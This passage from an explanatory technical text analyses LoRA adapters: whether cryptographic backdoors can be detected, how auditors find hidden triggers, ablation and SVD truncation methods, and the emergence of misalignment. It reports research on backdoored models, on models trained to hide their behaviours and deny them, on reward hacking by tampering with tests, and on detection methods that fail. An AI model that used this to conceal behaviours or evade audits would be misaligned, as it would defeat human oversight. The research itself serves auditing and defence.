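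This before-and-after comparison fails even under nearly ideal conditions. However, the theorem is about deliberately altered classifiers and doesn't show that ordinary LoRA training produces anything similar. Customers without the key would practically never set off the backdoor by accident, so the danger comes from whoever holds the key. The theorem also assumes that the bank sees only outputs. Someone who read the altered classifier's weights might notice what was added.

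Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple kinds of model, even someone with the full weights and training data could not detect the backdoor. One kind uses random Fourier features, a fixed set of randomly chosen wave functions of the input. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Neither proof covers transformers.

The proof for Fourier features assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for the ReLU network assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a set of fully interconnected nodes hidden in a random graph.

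### Do the assumptions still stand?

These cryptographic assumptions appeared to hold in early December 2026, although nobody has proved any of them and AI models had by then found several new attacks on cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The theorem about comparing outputs requires only that some secure signature scheme exists, so breaking any particular scheme would not invalidate it.

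On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not publish the methods, but said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which include signature schemes.

In a statement of 30 November, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic announced a faster quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. It also reported greater confidence in unstructured lattices. Continuous Learning With Errors belongs with the unstructured kind. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, Anthropic said it had found no new attack on unstructured lattices, and independent cryptographers who reviewed the work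 concluded that some of its other results strengthen the theoretical basis of unstructured schemes.

IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. These attacks take slightly less than exponential time, which is still far from polynomial. No efficient algorithm seems to be known for planted clique.

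### What targeted prompts and adaptive search recover

Most adapters don't hide a cryptographic backdoor, and a tester who correctly guesses which subject brings out a behaviour can find it with far fewer prompts than random sampling would need. If a behaviour appears on 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts but on 1 in 50 prompts about its own subject, about 150 prompts on that subject give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, compared with about 30,000 random ones. Both the training data and tools that read an adapter's weights can suggest which subjects to try.

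The gender assumption was easy to bring out once someone knew to look for it. Cywiński and colleagues used prompts designed to draw out the secret, and a small auditor model then named the user's gender correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. But they had told the auditor that the secret was the user's gender, so it only had to choose between two options. Someone checking an unfamiliar adapter would first have to think of testing for gender.

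An adaptive search can sometimes find a hidden trigger by itself. In one of Google DeepMind's tests with hidden instructions, the changed model avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks. Only 6 of the 50 starting prompts contained them, yet one run of the agent identified both the behaviour and the trigger. Once an agent has seen an odd answer, it can alter the prompt piece by piece until the behaviour stops. With a trigger like the 12-digit number, the agent has no such starting point, because a nearly correct number has no effect. Amplifying the difference between the models' logits can help if training has also made the behaviour slightly more likely without the trigger.

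Even after testers have found some triggering prompts, they may not know what the prompts have in common. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that they can learn this if the attacker planted the behaviour only through the labels of the training data, meaning which examples received the bad answer. An attacker can plant the behaviour this way only if the training procedure can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples. Testers with as many labelled examples of the same kind can therefore run the same procedure and get a model that also recognises it.

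This argument does not apply to a backdoor that an attacker writes directly into the weights. The proof also assumes that the testers already have examples with and without the trigger, and Kaneko treats finding those examples as a separate problem.

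## Which part of the adapter carries the change?

An adapter usually contains dozens or hundreds of separate updates, one for each weight matrix it covers. An experimenter who has the file can switch off some of these updates and leave the rest on, or change them in other ways, and watch how the model's behaviour responds. Four interventions are common:

| Intervention | How to do it | What it tests |
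|---|---|---|
| Remove one part (ablation) | Set B to zero in one layer, or in one type of matrix | Whether the part is necessary, given the rest of the adapter |
| Keep only one part | Set B to zero everywhere else | Whether the part is sufficient on its own |
| Rescale | Multiply the update by a number c | How the behaviour responds to strength |
| Truncate | Keep only the strongest directions of each update | Whether a few directions are enough |

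Suppose the clinic's base model refuses 40 of 500 prompts and the adapted model refuses 65, as in the earlier example. If the clinic removes the updates in the first 12 layers and 50 refusals remain, the removal has undone

(65 − 50) / (65 − 40) = 60 per cent

of the change. If the clinic instead keeps only those 12 layers and gets 45 refusals, they reproduce (45 − 40) / (65 − 40) = 20 per cent of it. The early layers are then necessary for most of the effect but achieve little without the later ones. Both percentages are rough, because the whole change is only 25 prompts and a single refusal moves the result by 4 points.

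The KL divergence between the full adapted model and the ablated one detects much smaller effects, but it counts every change in the output, including changes in formatting. The clinic should also test unrelated prompts, because an ablation that leaves the model incoherent will remove the new refusals without showing where they came from.

### Two layers that can replace each other

Suppose the clinic's model always picks the more likely of two words, "doctor" and "rest". In the base model, the logit for "doctor" is 3 lower than the logit for "rest". The adapter's updates in layers 10 and 20 each raise the "doctor" logit by 6.

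| Updates switched on | Lead of "doctor" | Probability of "doctor" | Word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 0.05 | rest |
| Layer 10 only | +3 | 0.95 | doctor |
| Layer 20 only | +3 | 0.95 | doctor |
| Both | +9 | 0.9999 | doctor |

Removing either layer's update alone doesn't change the chosen word, but removing both stops the behaviour. A researcher would therefore conclude that neither layer matters if they removed one update at a time, or that each layer produces the whole effect if they kept one at a time.

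If each update raised the logit by only 2, the lead would be −3 with neither switched on, −1 with either one alone and +1 with both, so the model would choose "doctor" only with both. Removing either update would abolish the behaviour, and adding either one alone would not produce it. Running both the removal and addition tests distinguishes the two situations.

Rescaling can also reveal the surplus. Multiplying both updates by c makes the lead in the first example −3 + 12c, so "doctor" wins at any scale above a quarter of the trained strength. The logit amplification described earlier instead runs the adapter at its normal strength and scales only the final logits. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) note in *Watch the Weights* that Ilharco and colleagues had already used weight differences to amplify or suppress what a model learned in tuning.

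The logits in this example add up because the two layers act independently. In a real model, layer 20 works on a residual stream that layer 10 has already changed, so even the logits may not add up. Testing every combination is infeasible because 36 layers have about 69 billion subsets, so experimenters often remove blocks of neighbouring layers instead.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, did this with LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B. These adapters let the model answer questions about another model's activations. Some of them learned from a model that was hiding a secret word, and they became worse at naming that word. For the adapter whose word was "flag", removing six layers of updates at a time had these effects:

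| Layers without the update | Probability of "flag" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| 0–5 | 0.00 |
| 6–11 | 0.14 |
| 12–17 | 0.69 |
| 18–23 | 0.73 |
| 24–29 | 0.35 |
| 30–35 | 0.19 |

Removing the whole adapter lowers the word's probability almost to zero, because the model can't do the task without the adapter. If the six effects added up, the probability would instead rise to about 0.83. Bersia and Gaintseva think the earliest updates support basic activation reading or the format of the answer, while updates in the middle layers suppress the word. Removing the updates in layers 18–23 raised the word's probability by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in all five adapters they tested, though each figure is based on only 20 inputs.

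So a part can be necessary for a behaviour just because everything else the adapter does depends on it. To find the part that suppresses the word, we have to look for one whose removal brings the word back.

### A reasoning adapter with 448 parts

A rank-1 adapter is easier to analyse because, for each adapted matrix, a single number at each token sets how strongly the adapter changes the output.

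Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained such an adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from the model DeepSeek R1. It covers seven matrices in each of 64 layers, four in the attention block and three in the feed-forward block, so its whole state at a token is 448 numbers. They compared it with a full fine-tune. Converted from percentages into numbers of correct answers, the results were:

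| Test | Base model | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 7 | 15 | 18 | 73% |
| MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) | 417 | 455 | 461 | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | 97 | 115 | 117 | 90% |

The lowest figure, 73 per cent, comes from 8 problems out of 11, so the differences between the three percentages mean little. Still, a very small update can clearly produce most of the improvement.

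Ward and colleagues ran the adapted model over its training texts and, for each of the 448 numbers, collected the 64 passages where that number was largest. A language model then described what each set of passages had in common and judged whether one description fitted them all. One number was large at the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it, another at single-letter variables in mathematics, and another at the numbering of positions in molecules. About 22 per cent of the numbers had one clear meaning, roughly the same share as among ordinary feed-forward neurons in the base model. The adapter's numbers responded more often than those neurons did to solutions, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that steer an argument.

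A sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 numbers together gave about 2,000 features, and the same judge rated 62 per cent of them as having one clear meaning. A combination of numbers is therefore often easier to describe than any single one. Ward and colleagues suspect that these automatic descriptions often miss a feature's true role. The descriptions also cover only when each part of the adapter becomes active, not its effect on the answer, which depends on B and all the later layers.

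Ward and colleagues measured that effect more directly with ablations. They set the updates to zero, first one layer at a time and then one matrix at a time, and measured the KL divergence from the intact adapted model. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. Feed-forward updates had more effect than attention updates, and updates to the gate matrix, which controls how much of each hidden unit's signal passes through, had the largest effect on average.

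They then removed whole groups of updates and repeated the reasoning tests. Without any attention updates, the model did worse than with the full adapter but still better than the base model. Without any feed-forward updates, it did poorly on all three tests and fell below the base model on one. So the feed-forward updates alone produce part of the gain, while the attention updates alone can make the model worse, perhaps because they were trained alongside feed-forward updates that are now missing.

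Ward and colleagues also used single directions from the adapter as steering vectors to try to show that they cause particular behaviour, but the results were inconclusive. They saw noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal activation, when the model tended to backtrack with words such as "Wait". Steering this strong may disturb the model in ways unrelated to the direction's normal role. Each direction may also contribute very little, with the improvement coming from hundreds of them acting together. The ablations are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it.

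### Separating the adapter's share from the base model's

A layer can look important to an adapter merely because it is important to the model. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, examined rank-8 adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 24 layers, trained on Chinese instructions, English instructions, code and dialogue. For each input, they took the adapted model's most likely next token, t\*, and measured

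effect of component c = | P(t\*) with everything intact − P(t\*) after intervening on c |.

By this measure, feed-forward blocks accounted for 58.4 per cent of the total effect and attention blocks for 41.6 per cent. But the adapters changed only attention matrices, so the feed-forward share must include those blocks' response to the residual stream altered by attention, along with anything they would have done without the adapters.

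To separate these, Zuo and colleagues used a form of path patching, which means replacing one component's output during a run and recalculating everything after it. They recorded each block's output with the adapter off, inserted it into a run with the adapter on, and left the rest of the adapted calculation in place. The feed-forward shares were then as follows:

| Training data | Share with the adapter | Reference without an adapter | Difference in points |
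|---|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 62.4% | 58.1% | 4.3 |
| Code | 63.8% | 60.0% | 3.8 |
| Dialogue | 62.5% | 56.2% | 6.3 |

Most of the apparent dominance of feed-forward blocks is therefore present without any adapter. Even the remaining 4 to 6 points are hard to interpret, because the reference figures must come from a different intervention, such as setting blocks to zero. Replacing a base model's output with an identical copy would change nothing.

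The ranking of layers has the same problem. Zuo and colleagues ranked the layers by how much the base model depends on them, and again by their contribution after tuning. The rank correlation between the two lists ranged from 0.63 to 0.89 across five adapters. But the tuning data did make some difference. The adapters for Chinese and English instructions shared six of their seven most important layers, while those for Chinese instructions and code shared only the model's first three layers.

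A cleaner test removed the trained updates for only one kind of attention matrix at a time. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions attention draws on, and the value matrices determine what information it takes from them. The value updates accounted for about 46 per cent of the measured effect within attention, and the query and key updates for about 27 per cent each. These shares come from absolute changes in probability, so they don't show whether an update made the chosen token more or less likely.

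Zuo and colleagues also trained new adapters on only the layers that mattered most to the base model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at rank 16, adapting 8 of the 28 layers averaged 59.1 per cent on commonsense questions, against 56.9 per cent for adapting all of them. The advantage nearly vanished in models with 8 and 32 billion weights. The experiment shows that a few layers can learn the task by themselves, but not that the same layers carry the change in an adapter trained on all 28.

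### Keeping only the leading directions

An update of higher rank has no unique division into columns of B and rows of A, so singular value decomposition (SVD) works on their product instead. It writes the change in a weight matrix as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the input, each u is a direction in the output, and σ is the strength of the connection between them. The u's are at right angles to one another, as are the v's, and the terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest. Truncating the update to rank k means keeping the first k terms. No other matrix of rank k comes closer to the original in total squared error.

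*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 ICML workshop abstract, describes an extreme version of truncation that keeps only the first term of every weight difference. The test cases were the 56 models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which have hidden behaviours and had learned not to admit them when asked. According to a post on the same method, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, truncation can preserve the hidden behaviour while discarding the training that taught the model to deny it.

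If so, the adapter stores the two lessons in partly different directions, with the behaviour in the stronger ones. Truncation improved greatly on earlier methods for models trained on synthetic documents, but barely at all for models trained on transcripts of the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had already found that models trained on demonstrations were harder to audit in general. If truncation reveals no hidden behaviour, that is therefore only weak evidence that the adapter has none.

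The workshop abstract also describes adversarial decoding, a form of logit diff amplification. It did about as well as truncation, and it still worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the base model as the reference, which is useful to an auditor who has no base model. But the logit difference then includes the effect of the prompt, so it no longer isolates what tuning changed.

### The twelfth direction

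Zhong and Raghunathan kept more directions and used them to recognise unusual inputs. They took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block. For each direction, they recorded the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the model's activations during ordinary conversations. They then flagged any new conversation with a similarity outside that range.

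A model with 32 layers has 1,280 such directions. If conversations are interchangeable, the chance that the n-th one sets a new high or low on a given direction is at most 2/n, so the false-alarm rate across all directions is at most about 2 × 1,280/n. This bound guarantees a rate below 1 per cent only after about 256,000 conversations, although the measured rates on ordinary conversations in the backdoor tests were all below 1 per cent.

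Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models that comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger is present. For four of the five LoRA models, it flagged every triggered conversation by the time the answer was complete. For the fifth, it flagged 67 per cent. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. The result was much better with other trigger words. For fully fine-tuned models, the average rates ranged from 93 to 100 per cent.

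One model had learned its trigger through reinforcement learning on poisoned data. In that model, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. This direction was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so truncating that matrix to rank 10 or lower would have deleted it.

A direction that separates prompts may not affect the behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore also removed directions from the activations, replacing each activation a with a − (a·u)u, where u is a unit vector along the direction removed. In a model trained to lose hazardous knowledge, this restored 77 per cent of the original performance on biology questions and 39 per cent on cybersecurity questions. This is good evidence that the directions helped to block the knowledge. In another model, trained to block harmful content, removing directions and adding a short prefix to the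 prompt raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6 to 82.1 per cent, though some of that rise may be due to the prefix.

Removing the direction u from the activations is also a broader intervention than deleting the term σuvᵀ from the adapter. It erases the activations' entire component along u, including what the base model produced there before tuning. Someone who wants to attribute the behaviour to the adapter should delete the term and test again.

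### Why the largest update may not be the most important

The term σuvᵀ changes the matrix's output for an input x by σ(v·x) along u. Suppose an update has two terms, with strengths 4 and 1, and a typical medical question has a component of 0.1 along the first input direction and 3 along the second. The strong term then changes the output by 0.4 and the weak one by 3. Keeping only the strong term would preserve 94 per cent of the update's squared size but lose most of its effect on medical questions.

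The importance of an update also depends on how sensitive the rest of the model is to it. *LoRA-Lens* compares query and value updates in five models. Lowering the rank of the query updates was safe, while lowering the rank of the value updates could do harm. This was true even though the value updates appeared to need less rank, because training had concentrated them into fewer strong directions than the query updates, by a factor of two to three. In the three models tested for sensitivity, the output probabilities were about 30 to 350 times more sensitive to small changes in the B matrices of the value updates than in those of the query updates. When ranks were set according to the strengths of the directions, the worst loss of performance was about 11 times as large as when the value updates kept their full rank and only the query updates were reduced.

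The nominal rank is no better as a guide. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports that updates with a nominal rank of 896 had an average effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry appreciable strength, of only 361. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) traces part of this concentration to AdamW, the usual training algorithm. There are several such measures, and they can disagree widely. For strengths of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is

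(4² + 1² + 1² + 1²) / 4² ≈ 1.2,

while a measure based on the entropy of the strengths gives about 3.2.

These numbers are not enough to identify what the adapter learned. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports a pilot study in which the size of the updates and the spread of their strengths were not enough to tell which objective an adapter had been trained on. The classifier also needed a comparison of the updates' directions with those of healthy adapters. Size also doesn't show whether an update helps or hinders a behaviour. In Bersia and Gaintseva's adapters, the early layers helped the model to name the secret word and the middle layers hindered it, which size alone could not have shown.

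### Several adapters at once

People sometimes train two adapters together, hoping that each will learn something different and that they can later remove one. If both are LoRA adapters on the same matrix, the model uses only their sum:

W = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂.

Suppose the two adapters together raise the logit of "doctor" by 6, and that their effects on this logit simply add. They might contribute 3 each, or 6 and 0, or 10 and −4. With both on, the model behaves identically in all three cases, so the training data cannot favour one split over another. But switching off the second adapter leaves a rise of 3, 6 or 10. The on-off test correctly measures the second adapter's contribution, but that contribution depends on how training happened to split the rise between the two.

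Nor does ordinary training push the two adapters apart. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, point out that the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is the same for both terms:

∂L/∂Δ₁ = ∂L/∂Δ₂,

where L is the training loss. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ were unrestricted matrices, every example would change both in the same way. Low-rank adapters can differ because their A and B matrices start and develop differently, but they still receive their training signal through the same gradient. Ward, Hu and colleagues think this is why LoRA adapters separated behaviours less well in their tests than small feed-forward adapters, each of which has its own hidden units.

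Giving each adapter its own hidden units is not enough to confine a behaviour to one of them either. In their main experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that the model could also pass by tampering with the test. When two feed-forward adapters both learned from every example, the model still cheated on about 22 per cent of the puzzles after one adapter was removed. The researchers then let examples of detected cheating update only the adapter that they planned to remove. Removing that adapter reduced cheating to 1.6 per cent, below the 4.7 per cent measured before this training. The adapters took on different roles because the researchers controlled which examples changed which weights.

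Adapters trained separately on the same base model are easier to compare, because each has its own before-and-after test. Their effects may still not add up when both are on. Suppose the clinic has one adapter trained on its letters and another trained to make answers more formal, with these refusals out of 500:

| | Formal adapter off | Formal adapter on |
|---|---|---|
| **Letters adapter off** | 40 | 45 |
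| **Letters adapter on** | 65 | 90 |

The letters adapter alone adds 25 refusals and the formal adapter alone adds 5, but together they add 50. The remaining 20 come from the interaction, so the clinic cannot assign them to either adapter alone. Separately produced adapters can sometimes be combined successfully. Suri, Baskar and Manocha (2026) report this in *FRAMES2LORA* for adapters that a second network generated from different segments of a video. Only testing the model with neither adapter, each one alone, and both together can show whether a particular pair interacts.

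If the clinic had trained the formal adapter with the letters adapter already switched on, the proper base model would be the one with the letters adapter. The formal adapter's effect would then be the rise from 65 to 90. Running it without the letters adapter would test it on a model it wasn't trained for.

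## Does an adapter mostly push the model in one fixed direction?

An experimenter can divide an adapter by how it responds to the input, rather than by layer or by direction. One part of what the adapter adds to the model's activations is the same for every prompt, and the rest varies. Several researchers argue that the constant part causes most of the change in behaviour, so a LoRA adapter acts much like a steering vector. If they are right, the clinic's adapter may push every answer towards recommending a doctor, while the base model determines the rest of the answer.

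### Splitting the update in two

Write ΔW for the update (α/r)BA to one matrix, and z for the vector that this matrix receives. The adapter then adds ΔWz to the matrix's output. If μ is the average of z over many inputs, z equals μ + (z − μ), and therefore

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ).

The term ΔWμ is the same vector for every input. The term ΔW(z − μ) depends on how an input differs from the average, and it averages to zero. For that reason the average squared lengths simply add up:

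average of ‖ΔWz‖² = ‖ΔWμ‖² + average of ‖ΔW(z − μ)‖².

The constant part's share of this total seems a natural measure of how constant the adapter's push is. However, it depends on the inputs as well as on the adapter. The toy layer from the first section shows this if 8 is added to the first number of each input while the adapter stays the same:

| Inputs | Changes made by the adapter | Constant part | Its share |
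|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) | (4, −4), (−2, 2), (0, 0) | (0.7, −0.7) | 7% |
| (11, 1), (9, 2), (10, 2) | (20, −20), (14, −14), (16, −16) | (16.7, −16.7) | 98% |

The share rises to 98 per cent only because the new inputs have more in common. In the first row, all the changes lie on one line, but two of them point in opposite directions and the third is zero. So an adapter's changes can all lie on one line without pushing the model the same way on every input.

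### Replacing an adapter with a vector

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on the feed-forward matrices of Gemma 3 12B to study tuned models that draw conclusions their training examples only imply. For example, a model that has learned to choose the riskier of two options, without being told which is riskier, may later describe itself as a risk-taker. In another task, the examples give distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities, and the tuned model has to say which city that is.

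An adapter on one matrix in a single layer often did as well as or better than adapters on every layer. The best layer was 22 for the risk task, 15 for the city task (Tokyo) and 2 for the function task (3x + 2). Adapters on every layer almost completely failed the city and function tests, probably because they overfitted the training examples.

Wang and colleagues then recorded the vectors that the best single-layer adapters added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. But the absolute value ignores the sign, so the toy changes (4, −4) and (−2, 2) would also score 1, even though they point in opposite directions. The result shows that the adapters mostly used one direction, but not that they always pushed the same way along it.

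A more direct test is to replace the adapter with a fixed vector. Wang and colleagues extracted one from the adapter's outputs, either by averaging their directions or by taking the line that best fits them (the first principal component). They scaled it to match the adapter's average output along that direction. On the function task, these vectors worked in early layers, but less reliably than the adapter. Vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on the risk, city and function tasks.

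However, on the city and function tasks, the researchers added the trained vector only at the codename, such as "City 12345", so the intervention depended on the text even though the vector was constant. Vectors trained with different random seeds also had low cosine similarity with one another, so a vector can work without being the one the adapter uses.

### How a constant push can have a conditional effect

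Wang and colleagues also trained models to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and to play safe otherwise. A fixed vector, added at the last token of every prompt, learned this almost perfectly and also worked on new prompts of the same kind. (Neither the vectors nor the LoRA adapters got the models to report reliably that they had such a trigger.)

A fixed push can change the model's answer on some prompts and not others because the base model's logits already differ between prompts. Suppose the clinic's adapter raises the logit of "doctor" by 3 on every prompt. In the base model, "doctor" trails "rest" by 1 when the patient reports chest pain and by 6 when the patient has a paper cut. The adapter puts "doctor" 2 ahead for chest pain but leaves it 3 behind for the paper cut.

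Attention can turn a constant push into a sharper switch. At each position, it compares a query vector with key vectors from that position and the earlier ones, and softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. Suppose the last token gives ten positions equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.1. A vector added at the last token changes its query and might raise the score of the trigger's key by 5. The trigger's weight then rises to

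e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) ≈ 0.94,

and the last token takes in almost nothing but information from the trigger. If no key in the prompt matches the changed query, the weights stay as they were.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their vector works this way. When they replaced the steered model's queries at the last token with the base model's in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They call this evidence preliminary. The result shows that the changed queries matter, but not that they match the trigger's key in particular.

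### Eighteen models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested the constant part on a much larger scale. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on all the linear matrices in 18 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. The 26 benchmarks consisted of 17 tasks with right answers, such as commonsense and medical exam questions, and nine behaviours:

- four traits, such as answering in French or as a pirate
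- three transformations, such as returning the last word of the input
- two maps, a letter cipher and a lookup table, whose arbitrary rules the model could learn only from the training data.

At the last token of each prompt, they subtracted the base model's residual stream from the adapted model's and measured the cosine similarity between this difference and its average over all prompts. The mean similarity for trained adapters was 0.91 on the tasks and 0.84 on the behaviours. For untrained LoRA adapters with random weights, it was 0.84 and 0.66. Much of the similarity therefore arises without training, so the high scores alone are not strong evidence for a fixed push. This is probably because the inputs to a layer have a lot in common, as in the second row of the toy example.

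The interventions are better evidence. Gröger and colleagues replaced everything the adapter added with its constant part, ΔWμ, at every adapted matrix and every position. In a separate test, they subtracted the constant part and kept the rest. The table shows how much of the adapter's improvement over the base model remained:

| Benchmark | Constant part only | Constant part removed |
|---|---|---|
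| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Cipher | 84% | 33% |
| Lookup table | 64% | 19% |

The constant part alone is therefore enough for most of the improvement. On the tasks, however, the adapter can do fairly well without it. If the two parts' effects added up, removing the constant part, which supplies 85 per cent of the improvement, would leave 15 per cent, but 61 per cent remains. Each part can partly replace the other, like the two layers in the previous section.

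The 61 per cent figure also depends on how the researchers removed the constant part. They had estimated μ at the last token of the prompt and subtracted it at every token. When they estimated one vector for the last token and another for the earlier tokens, and subtracted each only at the tokens it was estimated from, 84 per cent of the improvement remained. Removing everything the adapter added along the constant direction left 75 per cent. The constant part is therefore sufficient for most of the improvement on the tasks, but the evidence that it is necessary is weak.

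The evidence for a fixed direction is stronger for traits, where removing the constant part leaves only a third of the improvement. A habit of recommending doctors is more like a trait than an exam question, so the clinic's adapter may well depend on a constant push. The lookup table depends most on the varying part, as expected, because different inputs need different new facts.

The size of the constant part is a poor guide to its importance. Gröger and colleagues also trained the same matrices without a rank limit. The constant part then accounted for 95 per cent of the squared length of what the update added, compared with about 90 per cent for LoRA. Yet by itself it kept only 69 per cent of the improvement on the traits, while LoRA's constant part kept 87 per cent in the same comparison.

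### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Gröger and colleagues also switched the adapter on for only part of each run. On six benchmarks that required written answers, the adapter kept 83 per cent of the improvement when it was active only while the model read the prompt, and 12 per cent when it was active only while the model wrote.

The reading phase has a lasting effect because the model uses the cached results of attention for the prompt when generating every later token. This phase also produces the first token of the answer, which can set the language or style for the rest.

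There were exceptions. When the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B was tuned to talk like a pirate, the adapter kept 76 per cent of its effect if it was active only during writing, and none if it was active only during reading. On a task with one-token labels, activating the adapter in either phase alone gave most of the improvement. Experimenters therefore have to test each phase separately to learn when a particular adapter matters.

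### Training only the constant part

If a constant push is enough, we should be able to train one directly. Gröger and colleagues' "shift adapter" learns one vector per layer and adds it to the residual stream at every position, whatever the input. Models with the shift adapter averaged 74.6 per cent accuracy over the 17 tasks, compared with 74.5 per cent for rank-8 LoRA and 62.0 per cent for the base models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter has about 43,000 trainable parameters and the LoRA adapter has 9.2 million.

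The two methods also improved on largely the same questions. Of the questions that at least one method newly got right, the share that both got right was typically 82 per cent, compared with 51 per cent if their successes had been unrelated. Two LoRA adapters trained with different seeds had the same 82 per cent overlap.

The shift adapter's push also points in a similar direction to the constant part of the trained LoRA adapter, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 on the tasks, compared with 0.06 for the constant part of a random adapter. This is better geometric evidence than the 0.91, because a random adapter does not reproduce this similarity.

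Even so, a LoRA adapter may not use the constant solution that a shift adapter finds. On Mistral-7B, the shift adapter achieved 92 per cent of LoRA's improvement on the transformations, but the constant part of the LoRA adapter achieved only 30 per cent by itself, so the LoRA adapter had learned a different solution.

### A shared direction for emergent misalignment?

Emergent misalignment is a good place to look for a fixed direction because a very small adapter can cause it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses a set-up from earlier work, with a single rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a large scaling factor, α = 256. Like the toy adapter, this adapter can shift the output of the matrix it modifies along only one line.

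In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested whether tuning on different harmful data moves models in the same direction. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, they calculated a direction for each model from average activation differences. The directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from its activations at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 per cent. Removing the same direction from two other tuned models eliminated 90 and 78 per cent of their misaligned answers. All of these models were tuned from the same checkpoint with low-rank adapters, so the result does not show that other base models share the direction.

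The rank-1 adapter's output direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the shared direction, and removing the shared direction from the adapter's update reduced misaligned answers only from 17 to 13 per cent. Later layers must therefore turn the direction the adapter adds into a different one. A common direction in the residual stream is thus a common result of tuning, which different adapters may produce by adding different directions.

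Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the direction is not common to all the harmful datasets either. They fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and insecure code. The medical and financial directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and code directions had one of −0.04. Removing directions from the medical model had opposite effects:

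| Direction removed from the medical model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

The directions from the medical and financial models may agree closely partly because both datasets share a format in which people ask for advice. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code for a Qwen model, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the original.

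*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts on training prompts and those on evaluation prompts. This fits the idea that the adapter pushes activations in a common direction, but Gröger and colleagues' control suggests that even a random adapter would produce some overlap.

Attempts to replace these adapters with a vector have had mixed results. In the post *emergent misalignment on a budget*, single-layer LoRA adapters made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct broadly misaligned, but vectors extracted from them only partly reproduced the effect. The post concludes that a vector at one layer may not capture emergent misalignment.

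### Models that describe their own training

A single vector works better for a narrower effect of the same kind of training. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tested whether tuned models can describe what they have learned to do. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, had to say whether its code was secure. They trained rank-1 LoRA adapters on one matrix in one layer and compared them with fixed vectors. These are the shares of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour:

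| Training | Rank-1 adapter | Vector extracted from the adapter | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky economic decisions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 56% | 53% | 61% |

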